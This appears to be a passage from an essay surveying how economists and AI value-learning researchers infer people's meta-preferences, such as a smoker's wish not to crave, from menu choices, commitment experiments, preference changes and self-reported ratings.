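It is harder to tell whether u really is the higher of the two rankings. Ji shows that Gul and Pesendorfer's formula is a special case of a more general one, in which u is an ordinary preference over outcomes and v is the preference the person thinks she ideally ought to have. On that reading, v is the higher ranking. Suppose a man who crosses the street to avoid a charity collector has the same numbers as Anna, with keeping his money in place of the salad and giving it away in place of the burger. He keeps his money whether or not he meets the collector, but the walk is worth 3 to him if he crosses and 1 if he doesn't. Perhaps giving is a temptation that he is glad to escape. More likely he thinks he ought to give, and the guilt of refusing makes the walk worth 2 less. Crossing the street fits both explanations, but his better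 judgement is u in the first and v in the second.

So a rule like "trust the ranking people commit to" gives the right answer for Anna and probably the wrong one for the man on the pavement. We can't tell from their menu choices which of them we are dealing with.

### Preferences over acts of choosing

Ji's own model takes acts of choosing as the things a person ranks. An act (x, A) is the act of taking x from menu A and willingly giving up the rest. In the basic version she cares about nothing else, not even what she ends up with, and the act is worth

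V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

where v is her ideal ranking and r(A) is a reference option from the menu, against which she judges what was chosen. A positive V is something like pride and a negative one something like guilt or disappointment. The axiom that does most of the work, Relativity, holds that for any two menus there is an option in each such that the two acts of choosing are equally good. It follows that all choices from one-option menus are equally good, since they reveal nothing about the chooser.

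In Ji's example of a parent, the reference option determines which child is rewarded. The parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. Bob can have homework or television and picks homework 55% of the time, which scores 5.5 on average. Cindy can have playing outside or television and always plays outside, which scores 2. A parent who compares each child's score with the best option on the menu gives Bob 5.5 − 10 = −4.5 and Cindy 2 − 2 = 0, and rewards Cindy. A parent who compares it with the worst option gives Bob 5.5 and Cindy 2, and rewards Bob. Ji calls the first attitude pure paternalism and the second pure libertarianism. Anna's cost of self-control has the paternalistic form.

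Ji proves that the representation is unique. Once we choose a unit and a zero, v is fixed, and so is the value of each menu's reference option, though two options of equal value could swap places as the reference. If the person also cares about outcomes, the formula includes a third function, ũ(x), which her ranking of acts of choosing determines separately from V. Choices from one-option menus give ũ, choices from larger menus give ũ + v, and the difference is v. But a weight on V could not be separated from v, just as k could not be separated from the burger's pull.

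The theorem also requires data on choices that people don't ordinarily make, such as choosing "having taken the salad when there was a burger" as an option in itself. Ji grants that second-order preferences are hard to observe and proposes three tests, but reports no data from any of them.

One test uses a dictator game, in which one person divides money between himself and a passive recipient. The dictator first chooses in private between two menus of divisions. Menu A contains a fair split of $5 each and a selfish one of $6 for him and $4 for the recipient. Menu B adds a third option that gives both of them a little more than $6. Under ordinary preferences or the usual temptation models, he would choose B, since the added option is best for both people. But A lets him give up a dollar to be fair, while the obvious choice in B costs him nothing and gives him nothing to be proud of. In Ji's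 model, with his own payoff as the preference he expects to act on and the recipient's as his ideal, the best act of choosing is worth 1 in A and 0 in B. If he picked A, he would be giving up money to be able to make a fair choice at his own expense, and raising the payoffs in B until he was indifferent would put a price on that ability. Ji acknowledges that the test has a weakness, because choosing A is itself an act of choosing and the dictator may feel responsible for leaving the recipient with less.

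Another test combines people's choices with their reports of pride and guilt to see whether the fair split from A can leave the dictator better off than the generous split from B.

The remaining test avoids the problem that people care about outcomes by making use of that concern. A recipient who wants only money sees what several dictators chose in past games and picks one to decide his own payoff. The model predicts that he will rank the dictator who chose fairly when selfishness was available first and the one who chose selfishly last. The dictator who took the generous option from B and two who had no choice should tie in between. This would test the axioms directly, but the preferences it elicits are about other people's preferences, and the recipient holds them because they affect his pay. They might obey every axiom without our learning anything about a smoker's attitude to her own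 craving.

### What a change of mind shows

A simpler source of evidence would be the plans that people make and then abandon. A man says on Monday that he wants salad on Friday, and on Friday he orders a burger. He seems to have given in to a craving against his considered preference. But a learner that sees only his purchases can't see Monday's plan. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, start from the point that abandoned plans don't appear in data on behaviour, so the data can't contain the defining feature of dynamic inconsistency. They work out which patterns of purchases are possible for naive people and which are possible for sophisticated ones.

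Recording the plan isn't enough either. Suppose the man orders salad every Monday and switches to the burger on 70% of Fridays. On the other 30% his stomach is upset, and a salad is worth 10 more to him than a burger. On a good Friday the burger is worth 1 more. On Monday he doesn't know which kind of Friday it will be, so the salad is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 1 = 2.3 more on average. He is right to order the salad in advance and right to switch when his stomach is fine. His switching shows neither a failure of self-control nor a second ranking of the meals. This explanation would fail only if he switched every Friday.

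Cases like this are behind Strack and Taubinsky's warning about revised choices, and they also show why prices help. If the man is just uncertain about his tastes, what he will pay on Monday to have the salad should equal the average of what he would pay on Fridays, with any amount he would pay to avoid it counted as negative. A Monday price of $2.30 and a Friday average of −$1 would show a real conflict between his Monday and Friday preferences, as long as a dollar is worth the same to him on both days.

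Choices between menus also distinguish the two cases. A man with an unpredictable stomach would pay up to 0.7 to keep his Friday choice open, while one who fears his own craving would pay to restrict it. Economists have therefore treated costly efforts to restrict one's own future choices as the "smoking gun" of self-control problems. The evidence for such efforts is mixed.

### Paying not to see a story

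Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for people like Anna, who want a temptation removed although they expect to resist it. In six laboratory sessions at New York University, 120 participants each wrote down an incredible or strange event from their own lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter opened the winning envelope in front of the participants and looked surprised. The participants then learned that they would have to watch a four-digit number that changed every second, for up to an hour, and type in the latest number whenever a prompt appeared. There were five prompts, worth $2 each, but anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four.

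Before the task, each participant ranked three menus: no access to the story, certain access to it, and the open menu, which let them decide during the task. Normally, we can't observe what people who want a temptation locked away would have done with access to it. Toussaert therefore gave participants the open menu half the time regardless of their ranking, and otherwise drew a menu at random, with better odds for those they had ranked higher. In total, 87 people received the open menu.

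The most common ranking was Anna's, with no access first, the open menu second and certain access last. Forty-three people (36%) gave it, compared with the 8% expected from random answers. Just three ranked the menus like somebody who expects to give in, with the open menu no better than certain access. Another 41 put the open menu first. Because people could rank the menus without giving anything up, Toussaert also asked how much they would give up to swap a lower-ranked menu for a higher one, up to 50 cents or ten extra minutes of the task. Counting only the preferences that people would give something up for, 28 people (23%) had Anna's ranking.

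A ranking like Anna's has another explanation. Suppose that on one day in three Carla doesn't crave a burger and can refuse it without effort. On the other two days, the craving overwhelms her and she eats it. With Anna's u, the ordinary restaurant is worth 1/3 × 3 + 2/3 × 0 = 1 to Carla, the same as to Anna. Dekel and Lipman (2012) prove a general version of this equivalence in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*. A ranking of menus fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model with uncertain temptations if and only if it fits a model in which the person never resists temptation and is unsure what will tempt her. So even a complete record of a person's menu choices can't show whether she is avoiding the effort of resisting temptation or the risk of giving in to it.

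What she chooses from the open menu can help tell Anna from Carla, because Anna always eats the salad and Carla eats it one day in three. Of Toussaert's 43, only one guessed that someone with the same ranking would read the story. Of the 27 who got the open menu, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who got that menu. The amounts people offered also suggest that the 43 were more like Anna. Among them, those with some interest in the story would pay 20 cents on average to have it removed, and those without would pay 7 cents. People who thought they might give in paid no more than people who were sure they wouldn't.

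There was some sign of what the effort might consist of, since 52% of participants with no access to the story got all five prompts right, compared with 32% of those with the open menu. The gap is only marginally significant after controlling for the preferences that influenced who got which menu, and Toussaert warns that the sample was too small to detect modest differences. *Information and Temptation* (2023), a later experiment, studied information that people would rather not have. Almost half of its participants ranked menus as if the information tempted them, and again only a small share of those who felt tempted reversed their earlier choice.

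The rest had to make an effort to resist the temptation, which no record of their behaviour would show, since they did the same thing with the temptation present as they would have done without it. Toussaert's example is a ban on smoking in public places. An estimate based on relapses would include the ban's benefit to people who are trying to quit, but might miss its benefit to the former smoker who never relapses and yet has to resist the urge to smoke every evening in the bar.

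It is doubtful how far this carries over to cigarettes. The story was a small temptation that lasted less than an hour, in a room with nothing else to do, and Toussaert expects more changes of mind where plans stretch over weeks. Eight people in the experiment also violated Set Betweenness by ranking the open menu last, below even certain access to the story. They may have expected to read it and feel guilty. *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, by Dekel, Lipman and Aldo Rustichini, argues that the axiom excludes other plausible kinds of temptation too, and proposes weaker axioms in its place.

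### Signing up for more and for less

Outside the laboratory, the usual test is whether people will accept a commitment that can only cost them money. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of gym attendance that offered such contracts to 1,248 people. Those who signed would lose money if they missed a target for visits and gain nothing extra if they met it. Many signed up to go more often, and the contracts did increase attendance. But about half of these people also signed contracts to go less often.

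That is very hard to reconcile with a hidden wish to exercise. If both contracts set the cutoff at the same number of visits, someone who wants both would rather be held either to many visits or to few than be free to decide. The open menu is then worse than either restriction, as it was for Toussaert's eight. Carrera and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that people value unfamiliar contracts with a good deal of error, so some say yes to almost anything, though half of these gym-goers may find freedom itself a burden. The researchers found little connection between buying a contract and their separate estimates of how time-inconsistent each person was, or believed herself to be.

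A wish to please the researcher would produce the same pattern, since participants may accept whatever is offered to be helpful. Charging for the commitment should remove some of this effect and some of the noise. Toussaert cites an experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59% of participants chose a commitment when it was free and almost nobody did at 25 cents. The 59% may not have cared much either way, or they may have cared but disliked spending money on it. Toussaert therefore let some people give up minutes instead of money, and they turned out to be about as willing to give up minutes as cents. Courtesy could explain why participants gave up a few cents of a show-up fee, but it less easily explains why the people most curious about the story paid the most to be rid of it.

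Uncertainty about the future mostly hides demand for commitment that would otherwise appear. Suppose a woman would pay $10 for something that made her go to the gym three times a week, and a contract would charge her $80 if she didn't. If there is a one-in-five chance that illness or work will keep her away, the contract costs her $16 on average, so she should refuse it. Her refusal doesn't mean she is content with how often she goes.

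Naivety also hides meta-preferences. A smoker who would like to stop, but is sure she will have only one cigarette at the party, sees no point in leaving the packet at home, so her menu choices look like those of someone with nothing to resist. When Carrera and colleagues gave some participants information meant to make them more aware of their own time inconsistency, demand for commitment contracts fell, although one might expect people who know themselves better to want more commitment. Their estimates imply that offering the contracts left people worse off on balance, and that a plain subsidy for each visit could have raised attendance by as much at less cost to them. Toussaert mentions two other field experiments, on food and on exercise, in which the people who chose to commit tended to be already eating well or going to the gym.

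## What choices that change one's preferences reveal

When the smoker books a smoke-free room, she changes what she can do but still wants cigarettes. She can also change what she wants, for example by taking a drug that dulls the craving or by dropping the friends she smokes with. The amount she would pay for a one-day pill gave us a single number, w + m, but few such changes come with a price. Usually an observer sees only that her ranking of the options has changed since last year.

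In *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change*, Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2022) ask when a person's choices are consistent with her choosing her own preferences according to a fixed ranking of them. That ranking would be a meta-preference, and they try to recover it from her choices.

### Deciding what counts

In the model, an alternative is a list of attributes. The main example is an employer who ranks job applicants by years of education, years of experience, and gender, coded 1 for a woman and 2 for a man. A woman with four years of college and no experience is (4, 0, 1). The observer knows every applicant's attributes and sees the employer's complete ranking in each period.

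An attribute is relevant in a period if it affects how she ranks applicants. The clearest evidence is that she ranks one applicant above another who differs only in that attribute. But she may prefer (4, 2, 2) to (4, 0, 1) without ever ranking one applicant above another when only experience or only gender differs. The observer then can't tell which of the two attributes made the difference and counts both as relevant.

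The list m has a one for each attribute that counts and a zero for each that doesn't. With m = (0, 0, 1), only gender counts. The employer sees an applicant's attributes multiplied by m, entry by entry, so a woman with attributes (4, 0, 1) appears as (0, 0, 1), the same as every other woman who applies.

The axiom of Restricted Reversals requires that if two applicants look to her this year just as another two looked last year, she must rank them the same way. Boissonnet and colleagues prove that the axiom holds exactly when one fixed ordering of the filtered lists explains her choices in every period. Her underlying tastes then never change, and her preferences change only because different attributes count.

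Suppose that in the first year only gender counts and she prefers men, and in the second only experience counts and she prefers more of it. She used to rank a man with two years' experience above a woman with five, and now she ranks the woman higher. She must also now prefer a man with ten years' experience to a man with two, whom she used to rank equally. A change in which attributes count always makes or breaks ties between other candidates, and an observer can check for this. If instead only gender counts in both years, and she prefers men in the first and women in the second, she violates the axiom. Boissonnet and colleagues would suspect a missing attribute, such as a new affirmative-action policy. Since a researcher could make almost any record of choices satisfy the axiom by adding attributes, they recommend settling the list of attributes before looking at the choices.

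Their other axiom, Acyclicity, prevents her from changing her mind twice about the same attributes unless something else has changed too. If she moves from m₁ to m₂, any different list she adopts later must differ from m₂ on at least one attribute that she left alone in that move. The employer reconsidered both gender and experience when she went from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 1, 0), so she could also have moved to (0, 0, 0), where nothing counts, or to (0, 1, 1), where both do. She passed these over, so she can't adopt them later, and she can't go back to (0, 0, 1). But she can move to (1, 0, 0), perhaps dropping experience because the men in her trade have more of it, which is allowed because education begins to count at the same time.

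### What the theorem identifies

Boissonnet and colleagues prove that a person satisfies both axioms if and only if we can describe her with a fixed ordering of attribute lists, a set of attributes in each period that she is aware of and can reconsider, and a fixed ranking ▷ of the possible lists m, such that

m_{t+1} = the highest-ranked list that differs from m_t only on attributes she is aware of

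The ranking ▷ is her meta-preference. Without a limit on her awareness, she would go straight to her favourite list and never change again.

Three attributes allow eight lists, so ▷ has to rank 28 pairs of lists. The employer's move settles three of these rankings by placing (0, 1, 0) above (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). A further move to (1, 0, 0) would bring the total to eight. Any way of filling in the rest fits the data equally well, so Boissonnet and colleagues call the meta-preference unique up to an arbitrary completion. Behaviour doesn't uniquely identify awareness either. If the employer changes nothing for ten years, she may be content with how she hires, or she may never have thought to question it.

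The ranking also doesn't measure how strong a preference is. It places hiring by experience above hiring by gender, but it doesn't show what she would give up to hire by experience. For the smoker, it could show that she would rather have the preferences of someone without the craving, but it couldn't give a value for w or m.

Choices may not even reveal which attributes a person considers relevant. An employer who refuses to consider gender ranks applicants the same way as one who considers it but thinks men and women equally good. Only the first needs to have a meta-preference about discrimination. Boissonnet and colleagues can identify the relevant attributes by adding an axiom, Justified Indifference, which says that a person ranks two applicants equally only when they match on every attribute the person considers relevant. This axiom excludes the second employer by assumption.

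### Whether the person chose the change

Acyclicity restricts what can happen after a change, so a single change can't violate it. If an advertising campaign makes a man start caring about the brand of his shoes, and he never changes again, he satisfies acyclicity. According to the theorem, he has a meta-preference for caring about brands.

Longer records make the test harder to pass, but a person whose preferences drift at random can still pass it. Suppose that in each period one attribute, picked at random, starts or stops mattering to her. She then violates Acyclicity only if she returns to an earlier set of attributes. After four such changes, she would pass 22% of the time if there were three attributes and 72% of the time if there were ten.

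Deliberate choices can also lead to a violation. Suppose the smoker quits in January because she has begun to take her health into account, then relapses in March. She has changed her mind twice about whether health matters to her choice, so no fixed ▷ fits her behaviour. Boissonnet and colleagues give nudges, conformity and random variation in taste as typical causes of a violation. Her relapse may well have had a cause like these, but her decision to quit may have been highly deliberate.

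They also study a special case, motivated preference change, in which people count whatever makes their best available option look better. In a simplified version of their election example, candidate R has strong convictions, worth 9 to a voter who counts convictions, but is corrupt, which is worth −4 to one who counts honesty. Candidate D scores 4 on each. One voter watches a debate first, begins to count convictions and favours R. When she then hears about the corruption, she ignores it, because counting honesty would lower the value of her best candidate from 9 to 8. Another voter hears about the corruption first, begins to count honesty and favours D. After the debate she counts convictions as well, and still prefers D by 8 to 5.

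Both voters have the same meta-preference. They would most like to count only convictions, then both attributes, then only honesty, then neither. Yet they support opposite candidates because the news reached them in a different order, so a campaign, editor or recommender system that controls the order can decide the vote. Boissonnet and colleagues acknowledge that ▷ may reflect a person's values or merely her interests. The first voter would probably be embarrassed to discover her meta-preference for overlooking corruption.

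Even a change that someone clearly chose may have been a means to something else. Ji retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Sören Halldén about a patient whose brain surgery will leave him unable to tell either water from petrol or orange juice from grape juice. The surgeon asks which preference he wants to keep, and he keeps his preference for water over petrol. Halldén explains that the value of keeping a preference depends on how much more the patient likes one thing than the other. Coin tosses can check this, since the patient would rather toss for water or grape juice than for orange juice or petrol. His choice between preferences therefore follows from how much he likes the drinks. Similarly, an employer who stops counting gender because she is afraid of a lawsuit is changing her preference as a means of avoiding one.

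Preferences can also shift as a by-product of acting on them. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* (Vinckier, Rigoux et al., 2019) found that people came to like items more after choosing to pursue them, and more still if they got them. The effect appeared in both their ratings and their later behaviour. *Does choice change preferences?*, a large preregistered experiment with money lotteries, found no support for the idea that choosing something makes people prefer it. The results may differ because pursuing an item demands more of people than picking a lottery, but in neither case would they have set out to change their tastes. People may also just be finding out what they like. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel) derives tests for whether a sequence of choices is consistent with someone discovering her preferences, with separate versions for people who plan ahead and people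 who don't.

*Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* argues that whether people identify with their changes in taste is extra information that could improve how economists judge welfare. But this information may not be enough, because a person's past also shapes what they identify with. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes somebody who offers you an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. Her family punished her whenever she sought anything for her own enjoyment. Her generosity may now be genuinely hers, and she would say so, but it still isn't clear that her consent has its usual force.

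### People who see the change coming

The people in the model of Boissonnet and colleagues never expect to change again. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, by Bernheim and colleagues, they think about how they will judge their lives afterwards. If a person adopts a new worldview and then does x, she values this now at

λ·(x as her present worldview judges it) + (1 − λ)·(x as the new one judges it)

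The smaller λ is, the more flexible her mindset.

Suppose smoking is worth 3 and abstaining 0 under a smoker's worldview, while abstaining is worth 5 and smoking 0 under an ex-smoker's. Let λ be 0.5, so that a smoker deciding whether to change gives equal weight to her current worldview and the one she would adopt. If she keeps her worldview and smokes, she gets 3. Becoming an ex-smoker and abstaining is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to her now, so she doesn't change. Then she spends a month in a hospital where she can't smoke. Abstaining with a smoker's worldview is worth 0 and changing is still worth 2.5, so she changes. Back at home, she never smokes again, because abstaining is now worth 5 to her and returning to her old worldview and smoking is worth only 1.5.

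Suppose a smoker refuses to change her preferences and later adopts an ex-smoker's. The theorem of Boissonnet and colleagues implies that she ranks the ex-smoker's preferences above the smoker's. They would have to explain her earlier refusal by supposing she didn't know she could change. In the theory of Bernheim and colleagues, she knew she could change and chose not to. In this theory she has no separate ranking of worldviews, and when cigarettes are available she prefers whichever worldview she already has.

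*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* also includes a result about people who wrongly expect to keep whatever worldview they choose next. While their options stay the same, their choices can't cycle. A new way of life always looks worse by their present worldview than by its own standards, so they adopt it only if it scores higher by its own standards than the old one did by its own. Each change therefore raises this score, and with finitely many actions the changes must stop. Like Acyclicity, this doesn't fit a smoker who quits every January and relapses every March, unless her circumstances also change.

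When people foresee how their preferences will change, the change can be harder to observe. Bernheim and colleagues analyse a case with two worldviews, one of which makes every action more enjoyable than the other does. A person who starts with the worse worldview may move towards the better one in several steps but act as before until the last. An observer would see a sudden change in her behaviour and would probably look for its cause at the wrong time.

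### The same behaviour with one fixed preference

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction explains addiction without any change in preferences. In their theory, a person's past consumption affects how much she enjoys consuming now, and she takes this into account when she plans. Her craving is then a condition, like hunger, and her reward function stays the same.

Suppose a woman craves a cigarette whenever she smoked the day before. On a craving day, smoking is worth 3 and abstaining 0. On other days, smoking is worth 6 and abstaining 5. She is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.3. On a craving day, smoking every day from then on is worth 3/(1 − 0.3), or about 4.3, and quitting is worth 0.3 × 5/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.1, so she smokes. A tax that costs her 1.6 per cigarette, and that she expects to last, lowers the value of smoking every day to 2.0, so she quits.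 If the government then unexpectedly abolishes the tax, she starts again, because that is worth 6 + 0.3 × 4.3, or about 7.3, while continuing to abstain is worth about 7.1.

A person can deliberately quit and relapse while having one reward function and no wish to change it. An observer who ignores the price may take the quitting as evidence that the person wants to be rid of the craving. Hayashi's axiom of Current Consumption Separability rules out the explanation with one reward function by assumption.

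A person's other choices can help to distinguish a rational addict from someone who has changed what she takes into account. If the smoker quit because she began to consider her health, her choices at lunch should change too, whereas the tax gives her no reason to change them. Boissonnet and colleagues make the same point about the employer, whose political preferences should change if she really has stopped considering gender. The rational addicts in Becker and Murphy's theory also weigh future rewards the same way now as they will later, so the theory doesn't explain why a smoker would pay for a smoke-free room.

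But a rational addict can still value being free of the craving. The woman in the example gets 5 from a day with neither craving nor cigarette, and only 3 from a day with both. As with the standing value m, we cannot tell from her behaviour whether to call this difference a meta-preference or an ordinary reward.

### What data there are

Boissonnet and colleagues offer no data, and nobody seems to have tested their axioms on choices outside the laboratory. A test would need many rankings by the same people over time and a list of attributes fixed in advance. Supermarket loyalty cards might come close, since they record repeated purchases of products with known attributes, but they wouldn't record what each shopper had become aware of, or why.

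The most extensive field data concern cigarettes and prices. Using records from American states, Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman found in 1994 that people smoked less when prices were about to rise, as rational addicts would. Other economists later applied a similar method to milk and found that it also looked addictive. If the method works, such records can show that people plan ahead, but they may not distinguish a smoker who hates her craving from one who regards it as a drawback of her hobby, since both may cut down before a tax rise.

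Boissonnet and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrera and colleagues as evidence that preferences do change without a change in beliefs. Fake news about the European refugee crisis made people more likely to say they would vote for far-right politicians, and fact-checking didn't undo this. Barrera and colleagues suggest that the news made voters more aware of migration as an issue, which fits the idea that an attribute began to count. But the researchers decided who saw the news, so the experiment is poor evidence that anybody chose to care more about migration.

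### Preferences about preferences about preferences

The theorem can recover the employer's meta-preference only if it stays fixed, but people change their minds about what makes hiring fair. If she first ranks (0, 1, 0) highest and later ranks (0, 0, 0) highest, we could explain the change by a third-order preference, which ranks meta-preferences. If that preference changes too, we could add a fourth order. With enough levels we could explain any record, so no record would be evidence for the explanation.

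The same problem affects outside observers. In an example from Ji, a mother who knows how her son feels about housework tells him to clean his room, but he plays with his phone instead. His father sees all this and tries to work out how the boy feels. If the father thinks she wants her son to be happy now, he should infer that the boy takes pride in defying her, because otherwise she wouldn't have asked. If he thinks she is trying to build the boy's character, he should infer that the boy feels guilty. The father therefore needs to know which feelings the mother wants her son to have before he can infer the son's preferences from what happened.

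*Universal recursive preference structures* (Pivato, 2024) treats the regress mathematically. If a person chooses her preferences, she presumably does so by her second-order preferences, and to be fully autonomous she would have to choose those as well. Ranking drinks and preferences separately would also miss how the two combine. In Pivato's example, someone might most like to be a scotch lover drinking scotch, then a bourbon lover drinking bourbon, then a bourbon lover drinking scotch, and least of all a scotch lover drinking bourbon. A second-order preference should therefore rank pairs of a drink and a preference. Two drinks and two preferences give four pairs, which can be ranked in 24 ways. A third-order preference would rank triples of a drink, a preference and a second-order preference. There are 96 such triples, and the number of ways to rank them has 150 digits.

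Pivato's solution is to replace the levels with a set of types. A type is a kind of person one could be, and each type ranks all pairs of a type and an outcome. Because the pairs include types, one ranking covers preferences of every order. Pivato calls a pair recursively optimal if the type in it ranks no other pair higher. The smoker who went to hospital has two such pairs, being a smoker who smokes and being an ex-smoker who abstains. As Pivato notes, each of two optimal pairs can be better according to its own type, so recursive optimality doesn't tell her which to choose.

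Pivato asks how an ideally rational person could choose her preferences, and doesn't claim that people do it this way. But the structures show how much an observer might miss. Two types can rank everything identically, which Pivato calls being behaviourally indistinguishable, and their shared ranking can still place one of them above the other. Suppose one woman gives to charity out of warmth and another gives out of duty. They rank all pairs alike, so they always make the same choice from the same list of pairs, and both would rather be the warm one. We could still tell them apart with an offer whose effect depends on who accepts it, because only the dutiful woman would pay for a treatment that makes people warm. To use this test, an observer would have to know what the treatment does to each of them.

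Pivato's main theorem is that if only continuous rankings are allowed, there is a universal structure, into which every other structure of this kind maps in exactly one way. Continuous rankings are roughly those in which a strict preference survives small changes to the things compared. Some restriction is needed because there are always more rankings of a set of types than there are types, so no structure can include every conceivable ranking. Even if the only outcomes are smoking and abstaining, the universal structure contains as many types as there are infinite strings of zeros and ones, so no finite number of choices could tell them all apart. It also merges any two types that have the same ranking, so the warm woman and the dutiful one become a single type and their shared preference for being the warm one is lost.

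## What stated preferences add

All the evidence so far consists of choices. But we can also ask the smoker whether she wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, how good her days are with and without the craving, and how much she would like to smoke. Her answers might let us measure how much a day without the craving is worth to her while she is living through it, which her choices couldn't.

### Adding ratings to prices

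The prices she would pay for the pill, on ordinary days and on days when she has to smoke on stage, gave two equations for how she values free days while she craves:

w·R₀(no cigarette) + m = 1.5
w·R₀(cigarette) + m = 1

They contain four unknowns, the two rewards, w and m. Now suppose that every evening she rates the day from 0 to 10.

| Day | Rating |
|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 7 |
| Craving, abstains | 3 |
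| Free, smokes on stage | 6 |
| Free, doesn't smoke | 8 |

Suppose also that her rating is a + b·R, where R is the day's reward. On craving days smoking has a reward of 1 and abstaining 0, so her ratings of 7 and 3 give a = 3 and b = 4. If she uses the scale in the same way on free days, R₀ is (8 − 3)/4 = 1.25 without a cigarette and (6 − 3)/4 = 0.75 with one. The two prices then give w = 1 and m = 0.25. Each free-day rating adds one equation, and two are enough to find w and m from the prices.

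But she may not use the scale in the same way. Write a₀ and b₀ for the values of a and b on free days. The same prices and ratings now imply

w = b₀/4
m = a₀/4 − 0.5

If a unit of reward moves her rating by 8 points on free days instead of 4, w is 2. If a free day with a reward of 0 gets a rating of 2, m is 0. If it gets a 1, m is negative, which means she likes having the craving for its own sake. An unknown stretch and starting point for her ratings have replaced the unknown scale and zero of R₀.

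This is still progress, because we can study how people use rating scales. A researcher could ask the smoker to rate things that ought to matter equally to her in both states, such as an evening with her sister and a parking fine, and use those ratings to line up the two scales. This assumes that a craving doesn't change how much those things matter to her.

Having her rate both kinds of day in one sitting, while she craves, would put the ratings on a single scale, but she may then report how much she wants a free day instead of predicting how it will feel. In that case she will give a free day without a cigarette 3 + 4 × 1.5 = 9, and we will only have learned the price of the pill again. If she does try to predict the feeling, she has to do it during a craving, which is probably a bad time to imagine being without one.

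### Believing words or deeds

Ratings and prices are easy to combine when they don't conflict. It is harder to infer the preferences of a smoker who buys cigarettes on nine days out of ten but, nine times out of ten when asked, says she would rather not smoke. Armstrong argues in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that a learner built on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning could treat either her words or her actions as showing what she prefers, depending on how it models her rationality.

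The estimate of what she wants depends on the reliabilities the programmer assumes. Let d be the amount by which she values smoking above abstaining, and suppose her purchases and statements both follow the exponential rule, each with its own reliability β. If the programmer sets β at 2 for purchases and 0.2 for statements, the best estimate of d from ten days and ten answers is about 0.9, which implies that she wants to smoke. Swapping the two values gives about −0.9, which implies that she wants to abstain. With equal reliabilities the estimate is 0, which implies that she is indifferent, although neither her purchases nor her statements suggest this.

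Letting the learner estimate how reliable her statements and purchases are doesn't help. If neither reliability can be negative, treating her statements as pure noise fits the record exactly as well as treating her purchases as pure noise.

The smoker's words and actions may both reflect her preferences accurately. While she craves a cigarette, she may value smoking more than abstaining, but she may also place a high value on being free of the craving. Her words and actions conflict only if the learner assumes that she has one reward function and that both measure it. Allowing for a standing value m removes the conflict, but the learner could then explain every broken promise and polite falsehood by a meta-preference. To avoid this, it would need some idea of when people report their wishes accurately.

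One way to avoid conflict between the two sources is to use each to learn something different. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use comparisons between pairs of options to learn what a value such as safety means in a given setting, and demonstrations to learn how much weight an agent gives each value. They test the method on a simulated firefighter and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. An agent's reward is a weighted sum of its values, so, as with w and R₀, some convention has to fix the scale of each value.

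### When choosing is part of the outcome

Choices can mislead even when a person has no cravings and makes no mistakes. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) takes an example from Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin about a woman called Norma who has to divide money between herself and a friend. Suppose she has $10. Keeping it all is worth 10 to her and keeping half is worth 5, but if she keeps it all when she could have shared, she feels guilt worth −6, which leaves her with 4. So she shares. She would most like somebody else to give her the whole $10 without asking her. She can't arrange this herself, because if she hands the decision to someone she knows will give her everything, she still could have shared, and she feels just as guilty.

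This is the non-comparability problem again. If part of a person's utility depends only on the set of options, like the term h in the opera example, it doesn't affect what they choose from that set. Their choices therefore can't show whether they would be better off with a different set.

Menu choices don't solve the problem if choosing a menu also arouses feelings. Bernheim and colleagues let each stage of a decision, such as choosing a cuisine, then a restaurant, then a dish, arouse its own good or bad feelings. They prove that, however many stages we observe, any values for the dishes themselves can fit the choices. Many experiments implicitly assume that only the final stage arouses feelings, but the same data can't test that assumption. The smoker who books a smoke-free hotel room may do so partly because booking it makes her proud, in which case her booking doesn't show that she would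 be better off if the hotel banned smoking.

Asking people how happy they are captures the feelings that choices miss, but it raises what Bernheim and colleagues call the aggregation problem. Suppose Norman's state is 3 for hunger and 6 for fatigue, where higher is better. He rates his happiness 4 and his satisfaction 5. He has given hunger twice the weight of fatigue in the first answer and half the weight in the second, because the two words suggest different things to him. Neither answer shows what weights he would want anyone to use.

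Bernheim and colleagues ask people what they would feel and use their choices to infer how much each feeling matters. In 2021 they recruited 2,800 people online and had them divide small sums with a partner, for example by choosing between $2 each and $4 for themselves with nothing for the partner. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, fairness, unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction each option would bring them. The researchers then estimated how well each rating predicted the choices. Moving an option from the bottom to the top of the scale for overall satisfaction made people 39 percentage points more likely to choose it, compared with 31 points for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction. Guilt lowered the likelihood by 13 points and unfairness by 10. Guilt and financial satisfaction still predicted choices between options with equal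 happiness and overall satisfaction, so those two ratings don't fully capture what people want.

Bernheim and colleagues used these weights to value a case that nobody can choose, in which a computer assigns the money. Participants were better off by the equivalent of $1.03 when the computer assigned an unequal division than when they chose the same division themselves. For more equal divisions, the gain was $0.37. Anyone who used their choices to estimate how much they wanted an equal division assigned to them would overestimate it by about $0.80.

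The same method suggests that people can misjudge what it is worth to avoid a choice. Participants could sometimes take a fixed sum and quietly skip the division. Earlier researchers had treated the sum that left people indifferent between skipping and taking part as the value of taking part. Going by the feelings people reported, that sum was about right in one version of the game and about $0.90 too low in two others.

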